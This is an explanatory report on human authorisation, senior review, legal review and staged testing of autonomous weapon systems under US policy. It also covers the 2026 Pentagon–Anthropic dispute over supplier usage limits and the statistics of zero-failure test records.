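# Human authorisation and staged activation as safeguards for autonomous weapon systems

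## What is an autonomous weapon, and what happens when a person activates one?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select targets and engage them (use force against them) without further intervention by an operator. Early examples are the radar-guided guns that warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and a drone that searches for enemy radars, which Israel has had since the early 1990s. An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence (AI), but machine learning now lets designers build weapons for a wider range of targets, in places where civilians may be present.

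Once activated, an autonomous weapon can strike without a person confirming the target. Most human control must therefore come earlier, when officials approve the weapon, engineers test it and a crew arms it. The rest comes from limits on where and for how long it can operate, and from any means of stopping it.

### Classes of autonomy

The definition above comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject. The department first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the dangers of a hurried revision, especially one that shortened testing or left commanders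 and operators less room for judgement.

The 2023 text distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may still detect and track candidates, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself into the target. A "specific target group" is a discrete set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks that a scout has seen. Under the directive, a type of object, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of that model has therefore not selected a target in the US sense, and a weapon that can carry out the order is autonomous.

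An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon. It selects and engages targets by itself, without needing permission, but its operator can watch it work and halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Journalists and scholars more often speak of a "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. In the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, an operator-supervised weapon has a human on the loop, and an autonomous weapon without such supervision has the human out of the loop. "Out of the loop" can mislead, because a person still decides to activate the weapon and sets the terms on which it operates. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able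 to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no fixed level. Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", and the two camps disagree about what either phrase requires.

Definitions used outside the United States have much the same core. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, also defines these weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard view" and report that the UN expert group on the subject agreed a similar definition in 2026, which adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They think the standard view is too broad to be of much use in debate because it includes missile interceptors and even landmines. A definition can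 also be too narrow. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

Whether landmines count as autonomous weapons depends on the purpose of the definition. The ICRC treats them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the US directive excludes them from its scope. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, would exclude them from the definition because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets.

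Software that only recommends targets to people also falls outside the usual definitions, because it applies no force itself. CSIS disagrees and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

### The steps of an attack

Military doctrine divides an attack into named steps. For targets that appear at short notice, NATO forces use the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, where to fix a target is to establish its position. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a longer process for planned attacks, in which staff gather a pool of candidates and narrow it repeatedly. They study what each candidate is and what it contributes to the enemy's operations, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against others and put it to a commander for approval. Just before firing, the crew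 must still obtain "positive identification", which means establishing that the object in front of them is the one the commander approved.

An autonomous weapon takes over the end of this process using a target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the profile of a kind of military vehicle might include its outline, how it appears to heat sensors or radar, how fast it is moving and which way it is heading. Sensors measure the surroundings, software compares the readings with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the use of force. A simplified list of the steps shows where an autonomous weapon differs from a semi-autonomous one.

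| Step | What it involves | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be a target | Operator or machine | Machine |
| Identify | Establishing what it is | Operator or machine | Machine, by comparison with the target profile |
| Track | Following its position | Operator or machine | Machine |
| Select | Choosing it for attack | Operator | Machine, which treats a match as the choice |
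| Engage | Using force against it | Machine, against the operator's choice | Machine |
| Assess | Checking the result | Operator or machine | Operator or machine |

By definition, the classes differ only in the row for selection. Even there, an autonomous weapon performs only part of target selection as defined in doctrine, because people have already decided which category of object to attack and which sensor readings indicate a member of it. Sari finds no deployed weapon that performs the entire process, from the first search for candidates to legal validation, and expects autonomous weapons to continue performing only the last few tasks. Those tasks include positive identification, however, which is the last step at which a person would otherwise have looked at the actual object.

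The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun developed by the US Navy to defend ships at close range, is among the oldest examples. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Once its crew switches it to automatic mode, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement. Its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, and a supervisor can interrupt it, so it fits the operator-supervised class. Even here, the word "select" causes disagreement. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the UN expert group that a system such as Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by its controller and does not select them by its own reasoning.

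The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Its crew launches it towards a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures. If an emission matches, the Harpy attacks the source without a person confirming the choice. The crew approves attacks on certain kinds of radar in a certain area, but does not choose the specific radar to be attacked.

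Russia's V2U drone may apply the same principle using AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, reports that Russia deployed the drone in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Its onboard sensors and software reportedly let it perceive, select and engage targets where jamming has cut the radio link to an operator. This account comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Russia. It describes what the drone can do but does not establish whether or how often a V2U has chosen a target with no person involved.

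### What a person decides at activation

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it may select and attack targets by itself. The operator of a semi-autonomous missile chooses a specific target, such as a particular ship or formation. The person who activates an autonomous weapon instead approves a category of target, an area and a period. According to the ICRC, users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

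Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at a district where intelligence has reported three air-defence radars. An hour later, the enemy moves one of them into a hospital yard. Its signal still matches the weapon's library, so the weapon still identifies it as a target, although a commander who knew of the move might well have called off the attack. The weapon has not malfunctioned, but the crew based its judgement on conditions at launch, which have changed by the time of the strike.

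The ICRC therefore expects commanders to judge, before activation, whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the entire area and period of its use, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the types of target, the surroundings and the duration. Even with these limits, Sari doubts that the judgement can be complete before activation. The law of war obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. He reads this duty as applying to the actual person or object attacked, which cannot be verified until it has been identified. On this reading, part of the verification always happens after activation, and only the weapon can do it when it is out of radio contact.

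Current practice keeps the problem small in most cases. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature and do not become civilian objects between activation and impact. According to the ICRC, most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are loosening these conditions, with mobile weapons, swarms and broader sets of targets.

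### The same hardware in two classes

A weapon's class cannot always be determined from its hardware. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is "intended" to engage, and a software setting or an order can determine that intention. Just Security discusses the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that when an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack. An Altius used this way is semi-autonomous. The restraint comes from the procedure, which a force under pressure could change more easily than the drone itself.

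Homing missiles raise the same difficulty. Some lock on to a target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous because the crew fires them when the target they chose is likely to be the only one the seeker can detect. If the crew fires the same missile over a wide area with several similar ships, the seeker selects the target. The directive partly addresses this by classing a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior approval.

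Uncertainty about orders and settings also leaves the best-known case unresolved. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters in March 2020, and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The Kargu-2 could have been used either way, and the panel's description of its capability does not show whether an operator controlled it in Libya.

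Some cases are borderline even when everyone knows the orders. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the attack begins as semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is arguably selecting targets itself. The directive does not specify when the operator's original choice lapses.

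### Unintended engagements and the four safeguards

Safeguards are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense also includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department's directive lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as possible causes, along with broken parts. It calls for reducing the risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and does not treat a weapon that never fires as the safest. A catastrophic error is an unintended engagement, or a series of them, that causes mass casualties or widens a war.

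The earliest safeguard is approval, which is meant to keep a weapon out of development or service if its design leaves commanders too little room for judgement or if no senior official has weighed its risks. US policy requires approval twice for many autonomous weapons, before development and again before service. Testing is then meant to show whether the weapon behaves as its designers expect under realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

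Next, a crew prepares a particular weapon for use through a series of arming steps. Each step needs its own permission or physical condition, so that a single slip, a fault or an unauthorised person cannot activate the weapon. "Staged activation" describes such a sequence, though it is not an official term.

Stopping is the only one of the four that takes effect once the weapon is selecting targets, and it is meant to end a wrong engagement or prevent it from being repeated. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or request further input from its operator. With a ship's gun, a supervisor can also intervene. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot request input, so stopping it depends on the limits its crew set before launch and on a fail-safe, which is a design or procedure that puts the weapon into a less dangerous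 state when something fails.

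## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and fielded?

In the United States, three senior defence officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces put them into service. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the requirement in an emergency. Government lawyers separately check whether each new weapon is lawful, as lawyers in many other countries do.

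The US procedure comes from Directive 3000.09, whose current status is uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September. Searches in early December 2026 found no published update, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. The department may have issued a revision without releasing it, in which case the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days what changed and why.

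NSPM-11 contains few instructions for the update. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the military use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, so the department could keep, shorten or abolish it. In his letter, Gallego also warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead an allied government to restrict US bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to provoke such accidents by deceiving the weapon's sensors.

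### Which weapons need senior review

Under the 2023 text, every autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it belongs to an exempt class or an earlier approval already covers it. The Department of Defense exempts the following:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers
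- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Every exempt class except semi-autonomous weapons must also be limited to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so an autonomous weapon intended to target people cannot qualify. A Phalanx gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles under an operator's supervision meets these conditions. However, materiel in the military sense includes ships, tanks and aircraft, and the exemptions do not rule out crewed targets. A supervised air-defence system that can shoot down piloted aircraft could therefore enter service without senior review.

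Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary procedures for buying, testing and legal review. Department guidance must require officials to record why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

A new version of an approved weapon needs its own reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive provides no measure of a substantial difference. This gap matters most for weapons that use machine learning, because engineers may retrain the software often, and each retraining changes the algorithm to some degree.

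### What the officials check

The first review comes before "formal development", which for a major programme begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product for production. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after an early design review. Research and early prototypes therefore need no senior approval. The second review comes before fielding, which the directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use. A prototype sent on a real operation counts as fielded, so it needs this review even if the service calls it an experiment.

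The head of the military service or agency that wants the weapon submits it for review. A working group then advises the officials who decide. Its members come from the offices responsible for policy, research, acquisition, law, AI and operational testing, and from the military's Joint Staff. All of them must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so the company that makes the weapon cannot be represented in the group.

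The officials must confirm seven points at each stage. The table groups the main ones by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
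| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish attacks within intended limits, or else stop or request input | No separate item |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use take account of people and objects that are not targets | No separate item |
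| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and effects of failure | Protections are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear to trained operators |
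| AI | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must agree at each stage, so any one of them can block a weapon. At the first review they mostly judge a design and plans, and by the second they should have test results and trained operators to consider. Only the list for the first review has separate items for limits on time and area and for risks to non-targets. The directive's general requirements still cover these for every weapon, but the officials who approve fielding have no separate duty to confirm them.

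The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing the creation of those thresholds. The evidence must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill many people should face stricter testing than one that could damage a single vehicle.

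### An imagined weapon on the decision chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the US Army proposes a loitering munition to search a district for self-propelled howitzers (artillery guns mounted on armoured vehicles). The drone compares camera and infrared images with a target profile and attacks whatever matches. It can do this without a radio link, but it also has a mode in which an operator chooses each target.

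The chart first excludes weapons that an earlier approval covers and weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use. This drone has no earlier approval, and it is not intended only for semi-autonomous use because its first mode is autonomous. It also does not qualify as a supervised weapon for defending people or uncrewed vehicles, since it goes out to attack and may be out of contact. The exemption for non-lethal force does not apply because the drone carries explosives. The Army must therefore submit it for review.

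At this stage the Army has simulations, a few early prototypes and a testing plan. The officials might ask what would happen if a howitzer stopped beside an occupied house. The Army could propose limiting the drone to areas without civilians and to 40 minutes per flight. If all three officials accept the design and the plans, formal development can begin.

Two years later, the Army asks to field the drone. Suppose that in tests it mistook excavators under camouflage nets for howitzers. The officials can withhold approval until engineers correct the fault and repeat the tests. According to the chart, a weapon without approval must not go into service.

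If the Army later added supply trucks to the drone's target profile, the change would probably be substantial enough to require both reviews again. If it removed the autonomous mode before the first review, the drone would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. The drone might also be exempt if the Army used it only to defend a staffed base against incoming drones, with an operator watching. Commanders need specific approval to later modify an exempt weapon or use it outside its exemption.

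The example also shows that review depends heavily on how the service first classifies its own weapon. The service can ask the working group whether a weapon needs review, but the directive does not require it to. If the service wrongly classifies the drone as semi-autonomous, the senior officials may never see the proposal.

### Waivers and public information

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. By contrast, NSPM-11 waivers, which let agencies keep certain otherwise barred suppliers, last no more than one year, and agencies must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days.

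A waiver removes the need for the senior officials' approval and the checks they would have made. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but there might then be no one outside the programme who asks whether the tests were adequate for the way the weapon will be used.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires a yearly report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision itself requires the department to hold a senior review, which rests on department policy that the department can change.

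The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. There is no known public count of weapons that have passed the review, failed it or received a waiver, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials reject a weapon.

### The separate legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires.

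For an autonomous weapon, the last of these questions depends on evidence about the software. Lawyers reviewing the imagined drone would need to know how often it mistakes other vehicles for howitzers, and in what surroundings. If the drone had been tested only in open desert, the results could not support a conclusion about its use in a town, and the lawyers might approve it only for use in the desert. If engineers later changed the target profile, the lawyers' earlier conclusion might no longer hold.

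Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 does not create an international inspector or require states to publish their findings. A favourable review does not make every later attack lawful, because commanders must still apply the law to the circumstances of each use.

The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed the legality of its weapons since the 1970s under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whenever the department buys or modifies them, including those exempt from senior review. A weapon could pass the legal review and still fail the senior review because its controls confuse operators or because an enemy could easily take it over.

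The United Kingdom and Australia are parties to the protocol. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, which cover new weapons whatever their degree of autonomy. In 2024 the ministry added general rules for military AI in a manual called JSP 936, under which each part of the ministry names a senior officer to answer for its responsible use of AI. In the US, by contrast, the degree of autonomy determines whether the department's most senior officials must approve a weapon.

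Lawyers in Australia's defence department review new weapons. In 2019 the government told the UN expert group that this legal review is one of many points at which people control an autonomous weapon. Its "system of control" runs from design and testing, through training and orders for use, to evaluation afterwards. The published US rules are more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon and what those officials must verify.

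### How closely the Pentagon follows its own AI rules

Both US checklists include the department's rules on "responsible AI", which consist of ethical principles adopted in 2020 and a 2022 plan, with 64 lines of work, for putting them into practice. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the department applies these rules. The report covers military AI in general and does not assess the senior review of autonomous weapons.

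GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four projects said none of the project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. Four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs once it was in use, and the other three did not know whether there would be any. All ten had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

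Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that the projects included some closely related to autonomous weapons, such as weapons for target recognition and for defeating camouflage. GAO cautioned that its ten cases cannot show how common the problems are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. The project offices supplied the answers about their own work, and the survey ended before the department adopted a new strategy for faster AI development in January 2026.

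According to the report, the division for responsible AI, whose staff support these rules, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials thought further hiring was unlikely during a reorganisation. A council meant to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work remained unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares the completed share, about 55 per cent, with the department's target of 76 per cent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

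GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, which were still open in late October.

Officials must confirm that a weapon follows the AI rules, but they can hardly do so if its project office has no requirements that match those rules. None of this shows that an unsafe autonomous weapon has passed the senior review. The shortage also affects the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to which the division belongs. That officer has a representative in the working group and issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve formal development.

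### Can a supplier refuse permission?

The directive gives suppliers no part in approving a weapon. A company that supplies an AI model can still try to restrict its use by contract. Such an attempt led to a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US developer of the AI model Claude.

In July 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply the department under a contract worth up to 200 million dollars. The company allowed many military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Under the department's January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, responsible AI now meant using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and the company refused on 26 February.

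Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons in the future. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither of the disputed uses, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It held that the law and its own policies already set the necessary limits.

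The two sides disagreed about who should set the limit as well as where it should be. A restriction in a contract would still apply if the department weakened Directive 3000.09 or waived its review, so it would be a useful additional safeguard for someone who doubts the department's procedures. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the company may know little about the operation its terms would prevent. If suppliers imposed different terms, commanders might also find that a system worked for one mission and not for another.

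On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Those preliminary rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

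NSPM-11 followed in June and applies to all suppliers. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that military missions depend on. Companies also may not make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, unless they grant it a temporary waiver.

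The memorandum does not force a company to sell to the military, but once the company's model is part of a weapon, the company should have no means of switching it off. This prevents the company from withdrawing a system during a battle, or an enemy from doing so by breaking into the company's network. It also means that an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery must persuade the government to act. The military keeps its own means of stopping a weapon, and the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor them and take corrective action.

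*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy campaign group EPIC, presents the memorandum as a loss of protection. But Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks its purpose is to manage the government's dependence on AI that it did not design and cannot replicate, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

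### Is the senior review strict enough?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected to the waiver when the directive first appeared in 2012, and its concern also applies to the 2023 text. An urgent need is most likely to arise in wartime, when a new weapon has had the least testing and a mistake could do the most harm. The duty to notify Congress makes a waiver harder to hide, but it does not let Congress block one.

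Other objections concern the wording, which leaves officials to decide whether a new version "substantially" differs from an approved one, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether human judgement is "appropriate". The department needs some flexibility, because a ship's gun and a swarm of attack drones need different rules. But the people who interpret these terms work for the department that wants the weapon. The unclear definitions that Just Security criticises also affect whether a weapon is reviewed at all. Without published decisions, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the terms consistently.

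Defenders of the review can argue that its requirements keep weak proposals from being submitted. A service must persuade three senior officials with different responsibilities, and then do so again with test results. A programme manager whose weapon is poorly understood therefore has good reason to improve it, restrict its use or abandon it before asking for approval. On this view, few reviews and few refusals could mean that the procedure is working.

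Secrecy makes this argument hard to test. A small number of reviews could equally mean that services describe their weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid the procedure, or that they give up on useful weapons because approval takes too much effort. The White House takes a similar view of military AI in general, blaming earlier administrations in NSPM-11 for "undue bureaucracy". The annual reports to Congress could help settle the question if they list weapons that services withdrew or reclassified, as well as those that officials approved.

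## What can staged testing show before a weapon is used?

Staged testing can find many faults before they harm anyone. It can also show that a weapon's failure rate is below a certain limit in conditions like those of the tests. But showing that the rate is very low takes thousands of trials without a failure, and the result may not hold where the surroundings or the enemy's tactics differ from those in the tests.

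Testers have to trade breadth against realism. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), methods that cover many circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and limited to a few circumstances. Weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers therefore start with large numbers of cheap tests and use the results to choose which conditions to test realistically.

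### From software checks to limited fielding

The department lets each programme adapt the sequence to its weapon. The imagined drone that searches for self-propelled howitzers might go through seven stages.

Engineers first verify the software by checking the code against the requirements and measuring how well the recognition model sorts images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, so that they can't tune the model to those examples. The set includes situations unlike anything in the training data. This stage can reveal that the model confuses excavators with howitzers, but not how it will perform with the drone's own camera in flight. A model that misses its required accuracy should go back for retraining.

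In simulation, the drone's software flies through an artificial world, often faster than real time. Testers can try situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a howitzer parked beside a bus in fog. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and it may render a hot engine or a camouflage net wrongly. The drone should not move to the next stage of testing if it attacks buses in plausible scenes, or if nobody has compared the simulator with physical measurements. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, insists that testers combine digital models with live data.

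Next, engineers run the software on the drone's real processor and feed it simulated scenes. Decisions that looked correct in simulation may arrive too late on this hardware. Shrinking or converting a model to fit a small onboard computer can also change its behaviour. A drone that makes late or inconsistent decisions should not move on to the next stage of testing. Bench tests do not reproduce vibration, dust or the clutter of a real landscape.

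In range trials, testers fly the complete drone without a warhead over real vehicles and record each attack it would have made. They can add decoys and jam its signals, but the trials cover only the situations they thought to set up. If the drone selects anything other than a howitzer or leaves its permitted area, trials should stop until engineers find the cause.

Live-fire tests add the warhead and show whether the fuze and guidance work together and how far the damage spreads. Each shot destroys a drone, so testers can run only a few trials, which reveal little about rare recognition errors. An early explosion, or damage well beyond the predicted area, should halt the programme. In US usage, "live fire" testing also covers how well a system survives attack, which for AI includes attempts to corrupt its training data or deceive its sensors.

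Ordinary troops, rather than the maker's engineers, then use the drone in an exercise. These operational tests can reveal confusing controls, poor instructions and crews who trust the drone too much or too little. Testers also assess whether users can predict the drone's actions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. If crews cannot predict what it will do, that is a reason to redesign the controls or the training. Unlike a real enemy, however, the opposing force follows safety rules, and its members do not risk their lives if a decoy fails.

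Limited fielding puts a few drones into real operations under tight restrictions and requires the senior approval described above. For the first time, the drone faces an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Mistakes now cause real harm, and the crew may never learn of some of them. The drone should return to testing after an unintended engagement or an unexplained change in performance.

When a realistic test contradicts a simulation, the Department of Defense guidebook treats the simulator's assumptions as the likely cause. Testers correct those assumptions and repeat the earlier tests, even if the system passed them. The guidebook presents this cycle as a way to avoid wasteful full-scale trials, but it also warns against relying too heavily on simulation.

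### More software control, more checking

How much checking the software needs depends on what it could do if it went wrong. The US standard for this is MIL-STD-882, published in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). For most equipment, engineers rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. Under the standard, they cannot rely on this method for software, because the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". A program is usually written for one application, so it has no failure record like that of a mass-produced valve.

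Engineers decide how much checking software needs by combining the severity of a hazard with the software's degree of control over it. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation on the software rules, describes four steps. Engineers identify a hazard, determine how much control the software has over it, look up the required checks in a matrix, and assess the remaining risk once they know which checks the programme completed. The matrix gives an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most checking.

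| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for independent intervention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs a person or other controller to complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs decisions, and no action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
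| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it does not have to analyse the code, and at index 3 it does not have to analyse the design or the code. At index 4 it only has to carry out safety-specific tests, and at index 5 it does not have to do any of this analysis or testing.

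The howitzer drone could kill bystanders while out of contact, so its recognition software falls under index 1. If a supervisor had time to halt each attack, the software would move down a row but stay at index 1, so supervision alone does not reduce the checking required for software that could kill someone. Requiring an operator to confirm each attack could move the software to index 2, provided the drone also had independent backups for each hazard.

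A programme can proceed without completing the checks, but at index 1 engineers must then record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask a more senior authority to accept the risk. A representative of the users must agree before that authority accepts it.

The standard also fits machine learning imperfectly. Engineers can read the code of a conventional program and trace why it opens a valve. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data, so reading the surrounding code does not explain why it labels an excavator a howitzer. The department amended the standard in the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A 2024 presentation to the NDIA, a US defence industry association, reported that a working group had since found 62 gaps in it and was considering a revision.

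### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the drone completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so the true rate may be far lower.

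Suppose the Army buys 5,000 drones and uses each once. The last column of the table shows how many wrong attacks to expect if the true failure rate is as high as the bound.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected wrong attacks among 5,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
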